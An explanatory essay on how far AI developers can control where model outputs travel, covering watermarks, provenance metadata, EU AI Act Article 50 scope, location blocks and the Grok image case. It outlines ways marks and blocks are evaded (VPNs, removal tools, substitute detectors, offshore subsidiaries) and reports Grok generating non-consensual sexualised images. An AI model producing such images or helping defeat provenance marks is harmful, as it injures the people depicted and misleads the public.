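# Can AI developers control where their models' outputs are used?

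## What happens to an output after the model produces it

A generative AI model's outputs include text, images, audio, video and computer code, as well as the actions some models take as agents, such as sending messages or placing orders for a user. A developer can influence where outputs end up by refusing to serve a country, attaching a signed record to each file, or hiding a pattern in the content that software can later detect. These measures are blunt. For example, on 14 August 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, explained in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would leave a hidden pattern in the text they write for users in every country, although the duty to mark such text is European. The company's reason was that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region".

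Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was confused that Anthropic did not limit its marks to European users, since it adds the pattern while the model is running and does not have to retrain anything. Someone replied that the company cannot know, when it generates a text, where that text will end up. A company can roughly work out where a user is, but not where people will read the text next month, and Anthropic's own sentence leaves open which difficulty it had in mind. If Anthropic marked only the text it sends to European addresses, an essay that Claude wrote for a customer in Toronto could appear in a Berlin magazine without a mark. In early December 2026 the company still applied its marks worldwide, according to its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

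### Whose computer runs the model

A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system in its work. Anthropic is a provider, and a newspaper that illustrates its articles with an image generator is a deployer.

How much a provider can see depends mostly on whose computer runs the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider receives every request along with the IP address it came from (the number used to route the reply). Databases match ranges of IP addresses to countries, so the provider can guess where the user is and apply a location block, which refuses the service, or one function of it, to people who appear to be in a given country. The guess goes wrong if the user has a VPN (virtual private network), which relays the user's traffic, because the provider then sees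 the address of the relay, which may be on another continent.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model without the provider. Requests go to the user's own machine or one the user rents, so the provider doesn't see the user's IP address, requests or outputs.

### One image, from country A to country B

Suppose a user in country A asks a hosted image generator for a realistic picture of a railway station flood that never happened. The provider does not offer its service in country B, but the picture ends up there anyway.

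A provider has the most control over an image while the model is generating it. It has the request, the account and the IP address, and it can refuse. It can also add a watermark, a pattern that people cannot see but matching software can detect. Google watermarks all the images its AI models make, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes how. One neural network, the encoder, adds the pattern to the finished image, and another, the decoder, looks for it. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The pattern can also carry a short message, which is 136 bits long in the version Google offers to partners, enough to identify the model or customer an image came from. A provider could use the message to record the country where the image was requested, but not the countries where it will later be used, because even the user may not know those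 yet.

Next the server sends the file to the user. At this point the provider can attach provenance metadata, which is information stored in the file about how the picture was made. If the provider signs the metadata cryptographically, software can detect any later change to it. The usual format is the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which users see as Content Credentials. The only location the provider learns is the address to which it sends the file. If the user works through another company's app, that address is the app maker's, not the user's. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Text from supported models carries the watermark on all these platforms, but Anthropic adds Content Credentials only where the platform offers Claude's file-making features.

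After the user saves the picture, the provider can't see what happens to it unless someone shows it a copy. Saving can itself remove the file's metadata. Anthropic lists re-saving, format conversion and screenshots among the ways metadata is lost, and Gowal and colleagues note that the loss is often accidental. The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels.

Once the user posts the picture on a social network, the network can read any remaining metadata, run a detector if it has access to one, label the picture, or withhold it from viewers in country B. A provider has a say in these decisions only if it also runs the network, as Google does with YouTube. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), or Transparency Code, is a voluntary set of commitments on marking that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, have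 signed. It encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata but does not require them to.

A viewer in country B sees the picture of the flooded station, takes a screenshot, crops off the caption and forwards it to family. The provider's location block doesn't prevent this, because it restricts who may ask the model for a picture, and this viewer never asked for one. Each copy is a new file with no link to the old one. The most complete break happens through what the European Commission calls the analogue hole, when somebody prints and scans a picture or films a screen, and the new file contains only what the scanner or camera picks up. Signatories must design marks that survive even this, as far as technically feasible.

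A campaigner in country B might then print the picture in a leaflet on rail safety, or load it into another company's image editor and add stranded passengers. That company has committed to trying to keep the file's existing metadata only if it has signed the Transparency Code. The original provider learns of the leaflet only if a journalist, an authority or the railway company asks it to check a copy. After the code came out, the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, noted that fact-checkers had to upload a picture to each AI company's system in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

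The provider of an open-weight model is no longer involved when a user generates a picture. It can build a watermark into the model before publishing it, as the European Commission encourages, but the user has the whole model on a private computer and can try to remove the watermark. Signing a file's metadata on the user's machine requires keeping the secret key there, and anyone who extracts the key can sign anything in the provider's name. Signatories to the code normally have to keep such keys confidential, but the code makes an exception for local use, where they may have no way to do so.

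### Preventing, recognising, punishing

A developer's control over the use of an output can mean the power to prevent that use, to recognise the output later, or to punish someone for misusing it. A developer can have one of these powers without the others.

The provider of a hosted model can prevent uses of an output only when the model generates it or the provider delivers it. The provider of an open-weight model can take preventive measures only until it publishes the weights. Refusing to generate the picture of the flooded station in country A would also have kept it out of country B, but it would have denied the picture to everyone in country A who had a harmless use for it.

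A provider can recognise its model's output years later and in any country, if a watermark survives or the provider has kept a record. Finding a watermark requires a detector, software that reports whether content carries that mark. The detection rate is the share of marked items that the detector finds, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it reports as marked. A stricter detector lowers both rates and a laxer one raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Gowal and colleagues set their detector to a false positive rate of 0.1% and put 10,000 images through 30 everyday changes, such as cropping, compression and rotation. It found 99.98% of the marked images.

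Even a detector that finds practically all marked pictures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of unmarked ones can mislead. If a platform scans a million pictures and one in a thousand carries the mark, the detector will flag practically all of the 1,000 marked pictures, along with 999 of the 999,000 unmarked ones. If the platform deleted every flagged picture, about half of the deletions would be mistakes.

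A provider can also recognise outputs from its own records. Fingerprinting means storing a compact signature of each output and comparing any picture that turns up with the stored signatures. The signature changes little when someone crops or recompresses the file. Gowal and colleagues warn that false matches become more common as the store grows. Storage also costs money, so a provider has to delete old signatures at some point and can then no longer recognise those outputs. Logging means storing the outputs themselves, or records of them. It suits text because a provider can search the log for a passage.

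Punishing someone for misusing an output requires knowing who they are. Claude's text watermark doesn't identify a user, organisation or conversation, because Anthropic put no such information into it. An anonymous pamphlet in country B that carries the mark can be traced only to Anthropic, unless the company also has a log that ties the text to an account. The Transparency Code does not oblige it to keep one. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", and the final text made both optional. Signatories that do log must log only outputs, give users control over what is stored and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. There are good privacy reasons for these rules, but they mean that a provider can fully comply with the code and have no idea who made the flooded station.

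Even a provider that knows who misused an output may have little to threaten them with. It can close the person's account, but pictures they have already made stay in circulation. Signatories to the code must forbid deliberate removal of metadata in their terms of use, and a provider can invoke those terms. But someone in another country who crops a screenshot of the picture may never have agreed to them. The European Commission concedes in the code that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed".

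### The careless, the motivated and the organised

Whether a measure works depends on who is handling the output. Gowal and colleagues separate everyday use of an image from malicious use, and sort attackers by their access to the system and their resources.

People who carelessly re-post pictures often remove the metadata without realizing it, by taking a screenshot. Software developers can also lose a mark by accident. Anthropic warns that text from several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how random the model's word choices are, and developers change those settings for many reasons unrelated to watermarks. The mark can also be lost unintentionally when a passage is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other copy, Axios noted in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

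A motivated individual who wants to remove the watermark, or to use a service from a blocked country, has an ordinary account, spare time and whatever tools other people have published. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, a developer named Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. He says his aim was not to enable fraud. A removal attack is any change that makes the detector miss the watermark but leaves the content usable. People can also do this by hand. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but adds that it is then questionable whether the text is still AI-generated.

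An organised group, such as a fraud ring or a state's propaganda office, has money, staff, many accounts and its own computers. It can train a substitute for the provider's detector and practise on that, or have a different image model redraw the picture to remove the mark. It can also run an open-weight model that puts no mark in its images. Some groups will instead want to forge a provider's mark on content that its model did not make. A government could, for example, discredit a genuine photograph of police violence by making it test as AI-generated. To guard against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider can require a picture both to carry the right mark and to match a stored fingerprint. They regard perfect security as impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale.

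A measure that an organised group can easily defeat may still be worth having if most of the trouble comes from careless people. How much trouble comes from each of the three is an empirical question, and the answer changes, because one motivated person can release a free tool that makes removal possible for people who would never have worked it out themselves. The European Commission makes a similar distinction in the Transparency Code. The code lists the operations that marks must survive in ordinary processing. For malicious behaviour, it lets signatories choose, at least to begin with, which attacks are plausible enough to test against.

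## Deciding which uses abroad the developer answers for

The picture of the flooded station reached country B, which its provider did not serve. If country B is in the European Union, the provider may still have had a legal duty to mark the picture under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, even with no office or customers there. Article 50 requires providers to mark what their systems generate and requires some deployers to label it. A developer has to work out whether that law applies to it, and to which outputs, before choosing between a location block, metadata and a watermark.

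### "Used" or "intended to be used"

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, paid or free, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers based in the EU. Paragraph 1(c) adds providers and deployers based elsewhere "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Taken literally, paragraph 1(c) covers almost every AI provider in the world, because anyone can forward a chatbot's answer to someone in the EU. In Recital 22, part of the Act's preamble, the legislators wrote more narrowly that the Act should apply to the extent that the output "is intended to be used" in the EU. They worried that a European company could avoid the Act by hiring a contractor abroad to run a high-risk AI system never sold in Europe, then importing only the results.

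The *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the test in the recital's words. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, uses the article's broader wording.

The difference matters most for a provider that knows its outputs are used in Europe but doesn't want them to be. For example, a US company might offer its image generator only to American customers but keep seeing its pictures on German websites. The Act applies under the article's wording, because someone is using the pictures in the EU, but it does not apply under the recital's wording, because the company never meant them to go there.

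The article has a stronger legal claim than the recital. The EU's Court of Justice held in the Nilsson case (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. A test of intention is also easy to evade, because a provider could state in its terms that it intends no European use and carry on as before. But the literal reading makes a provider's duties depend on what strangers do with a file after it has left the provider's servers. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but "is used" looks fairly clear. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

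### The European Commission's middle position

In the meantime, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), or Article 50 Guidelines, contain a compromise. For providers outside the EU that have not put their system on the EU market, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the duties in Article 50.

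Because the Commission wrote "or", a provider can apparently rely on this sentence when a use was unauthorised, even if it foresaw the use. The US image generator could point to terms of service that forbid European use, or to a location block, though a block might not satisfy a court. The word "alone" limits the defence, because if the company also advertised in German or set prices in euros, an authority might decide that those facts and the stray pictures together were enough. The Commission also left authorities free to treat the outputs themselves as non-compliant, and the sentence leaves open what that would mean for a provider with no duty to mark them.

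The rule for deployers looks stricter. A deployer outside the EU has to comply if it foresees that its outputs will spread or be used in the EU, and the European Commission counts "posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet" as foreseeing it. Article 50 does not bind a deployer whose content reaches Europeans through channels that are both unforeseeable and outside its control. For deployers, the Commission joined those two conditions with "and", which may be an accident of drafting but makes some sense, because a deployer decides where to publish and a provider usually doesn't.

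The guidelines are not binding, and it is not quite clear when they took effect. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption would follow when all the language versions were ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted but gives no adoption date other than the July publication date. When the Commission last updated the page, on 5 November, it offered the guidelines in every official EU language except Romanian.

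So the Commission has either formally adopted the guidelines or only has to translate them first. This makes little practical difference, since the duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 either way. Faegre Drinker (2026), a US law firm, expects the guidelines to be the main reference for the national authorities that enforce Article 50.

### What a provider in scope has to do

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as AI-generated. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible.

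The European Commission defines "effective", "reliable", "robust" and "interoperable" separately. A solution is effective if it can find the provider's own marks and so helps people tell that system's content from other content. It is reliable if it does this accurately in normal conditions for every kind of content the system makes. It is robust if it stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if it works with other providers' tools, whichever marking technique they use. Google's test of its image watermark against everyday changes measured part of robustness, but not interoperability.

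Feasibility does not depend on the size of the company, so a start-up cannot use a shortage of engineers as an excuse. Cost does count, however, and a provider does not have to adopt experimental techniques. It must also offer a way to detect its marks, so marking every output is not enough to comply.

Under the European Commission's Transparency Code, signatories put two marks on images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata, because no single technique yet has all the required qualities. One mark is signed and time-stamped metadata recording whether the content is AI-generated, and the other is a watermark. Text that a user copies out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The drafters accept that detection may be less reliable for a few hundred tokens than for very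 long text, and compensate by letting signatories restrict the detector to verified experts. A signatory may also replace the two marks with a different technique if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. However, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company that does not sign may have to compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and may get more requests for information.

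#### Outputs that need no mark

Much of what a model produces falls outside the marking requirement in Article 50(2). The European Commission's Article 50 Guidelines exclude source code, very short texts such as captions, messages that only machines read, and an agent's actions in a web browser. They also exempt routine editing and other minor alterations, such as AI translation, but summaries must be marked.

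Marking is also unnecessary in some closed business environments, if three conditions hold. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design or a maintenance instruction. It must be meant only for a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations. And the company must not intend the output to leave that environment, and must have safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as isolated cloud storage or access that depends on a person's job. A carmaker can probably use this exemption for drawings its engineers generate for one another, but it cannot use it for a drawing it means to print in a sales brochure.

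A milder rule applies to AI systems built into physical products, such as a car's navigation system. Simple metadata is enough if technical measures stop the output from leaving the product. Both kinds of relief require the company to contain its outputs, which the provider of a public chatbot can't do.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source AI systems from most of its rules, but not from Article 50, which requires outputs to be marked. A developer that publishes only an open-weight model under an open-source licence, without the software that would make it a complete AI system, does not have this duty. If another company turns the model into an app and offers it in the EU under its own name, that company must mark the outputs.

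#### Dates and fines

The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave generative systems already on the EU market on 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking their outputs. Providers do not have to mark outputs that their systems made before 2 August. The Transparency Code's later deadline for interoperable detection, 2 February 2027, is part of a phased approach that applies until standards are established, according to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm.

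The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. When setting a fine, an authority may count what the company has done under the code in the company's favour.

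### Marking laws outside the EU

China's rules depend on where a company offers its service. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, bind companies that offer AI content-generation services to the public in mainland China. If a provider doesn't offer its service there, a picture that reaches China should create no duty for it under these rules. Providers in scope must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and must record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The EU's Transparency Code leaves logging optional.

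Article 10 of the Chinese measures bans anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, and from supplying tools or services for doing so. Article 50 of the AI Act has no such ban. Its duties fall on providers and deployers, so a private person who strips a mark from a picture does not break it. In the EU, bans on removing marks appear mostly in terms of service, and signatories to the code have promised to include one in theirs.

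California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and later postponed to 2 August 2026, covers any company whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. The company must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. Text is exempt. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the hidden disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

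India's amended Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require online services that let people create synthetic audio or images to label them and, where technically feasible, to embed permanent metadata. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to label generative AI outputs. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

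Read literally, paragraph 1(c) of the AI Act makes a provider's duty depend on where a single output ends up. None of these other laws does that, though South Korea's comes closest, with its test of effects on the market or on users.

### Three cases

A US company that sells a chatbot to customers in several EU countries has placed a system on the EU market, so whether the AI Act applies to it doesn't depend on where its outputs go. Article 50(2) requires the company to mark "the outputs of the AI system", with no exception for outputs it delivers outside the EU. If the company runs one system for the whole world, those words seem to include an essay for a customer in Toronto. The company could argue that the EU has no interest in a Canadian essay, or it could run a separate system without marks for the rest of the world. But a company with European customers could hardly claim that it couldn't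 foresee such an essay reaching Europe. Marking all outputs, as Anthropic does, avoids the argument.

If a French bank builds a customer assistant on the US company's model and launches it under its own name, the bank is the provider of the assistant. It may rely on marks the model already adds, but it is responsible if they fall short.

A US company might accept only American customers for its chatbot. If one customer, a consultant in Chicago, has the chatbot write a report on Paris rents and emails it to a client in Paris, the output is being used in the EU, so the company is in scope under the literal wording of Article 2. Under the Article 50 Guidelines it probably isn't, because the company had nothing to do with the email and a single emailed report is an incidental use. That could change if the company sold the chatbot as a tool for writing to European clients.

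The consultant is a deployer because she uses the chatbot for work, and she foresaw the report's use in Paris because she sent it there herself. She doesn't have to label the text, because that duty covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the European Commission does not count private correspondence as published, even when it is professional. The duty to label deepfakes, however, is not limited to published material. The Commission's examples include a synthetic chief executive congratulating employees, and it also counts realistic images of things that could exist, even if they don't. An AI picture of a Paris street that looks like a photograph may therefore need a label.

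The client then posts the report on a public French website. The client never used the chatbot and so isn't a deployer. The consultant did not foresee the posting, and the provider is probably out of scope. AI-written text about a matter of public interest can therefore appear on the site although nobody had a duty under Article 50 to mark or label it.

Whether Article 50 covers a deepfake made in Brazil and seen in Spain depends mostly on who made it and where they posted it. If a São Paulo advertising agency generates a video of a footballer praising a soft drink and shows it on Spanish television, it must label the video. In the Commission's view, it must also label the video if the agency posts it only on its public website, in Portuguese, for Brazilian buyers, because anyone in the world can visit the site. This is hard to reconcile with recital 22, since the agency never intended anyone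 in Spain to see the video. If the agency shows the video only to subscribers and one of them leaks it, Article 50 probably does not bind the agency.

The label has to be something people can see or hear. The agency can't rely on a hidden mark that the video generator added.

A football fan who makes the same video for fun has no duty to label it, even if a million people in Spain watch it on a social network. The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, and the Commission lists deepfakes on social media among its examples of such use. A fan who regularly earns money from such videos loses the exemption. Whether or not the fan is exempt, the provider of the video generator must mark the video if it offers the generator in the EU. If it offers the generator only in Brazil, it is in the same position as the American chatbot company whose customer emailed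 Paris.

The social network that shows the video in Spain is not a deployer if it only distributes other people's content. Very large networks must still assess and reduce systemic risks under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures they can take.

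## Blocking access by location

A US company that wants to sell its chatbot only inside the United States has to work out which visitors are there. It can look up their IP addresses, request location data from their phones, check their telephone numbers and bank cards, or require a passport. Some of these checks give a fairly good idea of where a person is, while others show something else, such as where the person opened a bank account.

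### How a service decides where someone is

Because an IP address does not contain a country, database companies have to infer one. They start with records from regional registries, which allocate blocks of addresses to network operators and publish the country in which each operator registered. They then correct these records with other evidence, such as how long a signal takes to reach an address from servers in known places. A lookup has little effect on the visitor's privacy, because the provider needs the address anyway to reply.

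The databases identify countries much more accurately than cities, but average accuracy can be misleading. A database could be right about 99% of all addresses and wrong about a tenth of those in one small country whose operators rent addresses from abroad. A roaming phone usually gets its address from its home network, so an IP block on China would refuse a Chinese tourist in Rome and admit a French tourist in Shanghai. It would also refuse an engineer in Toronto whose employer sends all office traffic through Shanghai. Apart from these errors, the block stops people who don't try to get round it, but not those whose VPN has a relay in a permitted country.

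An app or website can ask the user for permission to read their phone's position, which the phone works out from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. This catches many VPN users, because a VPN changes the IP address but not the phone's position. It doesn't catch people who install software that reports false coordinates, and it shuts out users in permitted countries who don't want to share their location. Their reluctance is reasonable, because the provider needs only the country and the phone can report the street. A provider can have the app convert the coordinates into a country on the phone and send only that, but users have to trust that it does.

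A telephone number or payment card shows where a user signed up for it, which may not be where the user is now. The number's country code identifies the country that issued it, and the card's first digits identify the bank. Checking them stops people whose only number and card come from a blocked country, including many who have a VPN. A determined user can rent a foreign number just long enough to receive a confirmation code, or buy access from a reseller. A Chinese student in Toronto who still has her Shanghai number and her parents' bank card fails both checks, although the provider serves Canada. Requiring a number also reduces users' privacy, because it links each account to a telephone company that may know the user's legal name. Card checks reveal little more about paying customers, but extending them to free accounts would mean demanding cards from people who pay nothing.

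Identity checks are the most intrusive method. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical government photo ID, not a scan or digital driving licence, and sometimes for a live selfie. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them there, for example when a user appeals. An honest person can fail because of a blurry photo or an expired document, and someone with no photo ID can't pass. Anthropic has listed opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for banning people after verification.

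A genuine passport shows its holder's nationality but not their location. Nationality matters if a government restricts access by nationality instead of place. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An IP address doesn't show whether a user in Boston is Canadian or American. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. AI companies now need to consider whether they should have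 controls that establish users' nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. RTÉ reported that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs. Chinese companies could get access without hiding their location by setting up subsidiaries abroad, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report on the growing number in Singapore. A Singapore subsidiary has a Singapore IP address, phone number and bank card, so it passes location checks even though its owners are in China.

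In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to bar companies whose ownership subjects them to control from regions it doesn't serve, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a region. Anthropic's reason, given in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), was that governments such as China's can legally compel these companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what their employees prefer.

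Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the Singapore firm, which is below the threshold, even though it controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's broader wording about control would still cover this arrangement, but Anthropic could act only if it found out. To verify a business, Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, which show where a firm is registered but not who owns it. The rule also shuts out staff in Singapore who have nothing to do with the Chinese state. Shareholders lose the most privacy, because the provider has to find out who they are.

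### How many people get in

Suppose a million people in a blocked country want to use a hosted chatbot. A tenth of them use a VPN with a relay in a permitted country, and the provider's database wrongly places 1% of the rest in a permitted country. These figures are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic, and real VPN use varies widely between countries.

Suppose a million people in a blocked region try to use a model, and 100,000 of them get in by using a VPN. If the location database wrongly places 1% of the other 900,000 outside the region, another 9,000 get in. The block then stops 891,000 people and lets in 109,000. A perfect database would reduce the number who get in only to 100,000, because VPN users account for more than nine-tenths of them.

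The provider could also block the addresses of known VPN services. If this caught 80% of the VPN users in the blocked country, 20,000 of them would still get in. Together with the 9,000 people whose location is misidentified, the total getting through would fall to 29,000. But many permitted users also use VPNs, often because their employers require it. If the chatbot has 20 million users in permitted countries and 5% of them use a VPN, the same filter would block 800,000 of them until they turned their VPNs off, ten times the 80,000 people it would stop in the blocked country.

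None of this affects outputs that permitted users send into the blocked country. Suppose people there read a million of the chatbot's outputs each month in emails, websites and social media posts from abroad. Even if the provider blocked all of the 109,000, those million outputs would still arrive, just as the picture of the flooded station reached country B.

A permitted customer can also give people in a blocked country access to the model itself by building an app on it, since the provider sees only the app maker's address.

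### X's block on Grok

In January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X put a location block on one function of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Musk had announced on 29 December 2025 that people could use Grok to edit images posted on X. The non-profit Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* cites these figures.

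X first restricted image generation to paying users. According to TechSpot, the limit applied only to requests made to Grok in public replies, and free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the app.

On 14 January X announced stricter measures. It said it had stopped the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing, for all users. In a statement quoted by DW, it also said it now used a geoblock to stop users generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Those jurisdictions included the UK.

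X's statement covered the Grok account and the version of Grok built into X, but Grok also had a separate app and website. Within two days, The Guardian had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them undressing to bikinis. According to LBC, the reporters used the standalone tool, Grok Imagine. They could also post the result on X, where anyone with an account could see it within seconds. X may have been identifying its users' countries correctly, but it had blocked only some of the ways to use Grok.

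Nine Reuters reporters later prompted Grok and found that it still made sexualised images of people, even when told the people had not consented, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. The reporters tested Grok's refusals more than X's blocking by location.

By March, X and xAI no longer relied on location. Their lawyers told Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, that safeguards against images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. They categorically denied that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, without any check that he had agreed.

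The lawyers repeated Offlimits' prompts and said that Grok inside X refused them, but this didn't persuade the Amsterdam judge. The companies had also argued that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance, and they had not tested prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because such prompts are prohibited. It was also unclear why the new safeguards covered Grok inside X and the chatbot's website but apparently not the standalone app.

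The judge banned xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people without their consent, if those people live in the Netherlands. Each of the three companies in the case faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, for breaking the orders against it. Blocking users by location can't satisfy this order, because the ban depends on where the person in the picture lives. A user in Brazil can upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht, and xAI couldn't learn from the user's IP address, passport or bank card that she lives there. In practice, the company has to refuse such requests from everyone.

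The judge also banned xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands. This order does depend on place, because the people shown may be fictional and so have no place of residence. The judge noted that a Dutch court can't rule on whether distributing images of fictional people outside the Netherlands is lawful.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new measures a "welcome development" but continued the investigation.

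In the same update, Ofcom (2026) said it still wanted answers about what had gone wrong. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet decided whether X had broken them. Britain's Online Safety Act has much the same gap as X's block. Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images because the Act doesn't cover that, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.

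A company that blocks a function only where it is illegal also has to keep track of changes in the law. The EU's ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, for example, took effect in the first week of December 2026 (Vergnolle 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

### What courts accept as an adequate block

In July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on location blocks that users can bypass, in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting*, a case about Anne Frank's diary. Parts of her manuscripts are under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but free to use in Belgium. In 2021 a Belgian association put a scholarly edition online for free and blocked visitors with IP addresses from countries where the copyright still applied. Other visitors had to click a box confirming their location. The Anne Frank Fund, which owns the copyright, sued because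 Dutch readers could still access the edition with a VPN.

The CJEU held that a publisher using a "state of the art" block has not communicated the work to the Dutch public, even though some Dutch people can read it through a VPN. If a block had to be perfect, a copyright that survives in one country would in practice keep the work offline in all the others. The court did not list which techniques qualify, and left the Dutch Supreme Court to decide whether this block does.

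The judges did not consider the green box effective, because it depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. They also refused to require a login and password, which would have protected the copyright better but deprived Belgians of free access. If a block is not effective, the publisher, not the VPN provider, is responsible for the resulting communication.

This is a copyright ruling, so an AI provider could rely on it only by analogy. The analogy is quite good on the question of intention. The CJEU treated an effective block as showing that the publisher intended to keep people out, and under recital 22 of the AI Act it matters whether a provider intended its outputs to be used in the EU. A US image generator with an up-to-date IP block could argue that it had no such intention. A provider that only forbids European use in its terms of service has a weaker argument, because its terms work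 much like the green box.

The analogy is weaker for logins. To protect free public access to a historical work, the CJEU did not require the diary's publishers to add a login. Commercial AI services commonly require an account already, and many take payment, so checking which country issued a customer's card would add little burden. A court might therefore expect more from a chatbot company than from the diary's publishers. It would also have to decide whether a block that lets known VPN addresses through can still be state of the art.

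A good location block would not have helped xAI in Amsterdam either. The diary's publishers only had to keep out visitors from certain countries, and their block could be adequate even if a few got through. The order against xAI concerns the images Grok makes, and the judge looked at whether Grok still made them.

### Closed deployments

The strongest form of access control is a closed deployment, in which a provider or its customer admits only named people and keeps the outputs inside one organisation's systems. The organisation runs the model on its own servers or in an isolated part of a cloud, and gives accounts only to staff who need them. It can disconnect the system from the internet, disable copying to outside devices and scan outgoing email for text the model wrote. An open-weight model suits this well, although its provider then has no part in the control.

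Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. That limits who can use the model, but it doesn't by itself keep the outputs on the partners' computers. The June order still applied to Mythos 5 despite the restricted release. A partner can employ foreign nationals, and restricting access to certain organisations doesn't separate those employees from their American colleagues.

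The drawback of a closed deployment is that nobody else can use it. Its outputs can still leave in ways the organisation's software doesn't detect. An employee can photograph the screen with a private phone, retype a paragraph at home or remember it. Someone can paste a passage into a report that a client receives three months later. If the model is an agent with email access, it can send content out itself, so the organisation has to decide in advance which recipients to allow.

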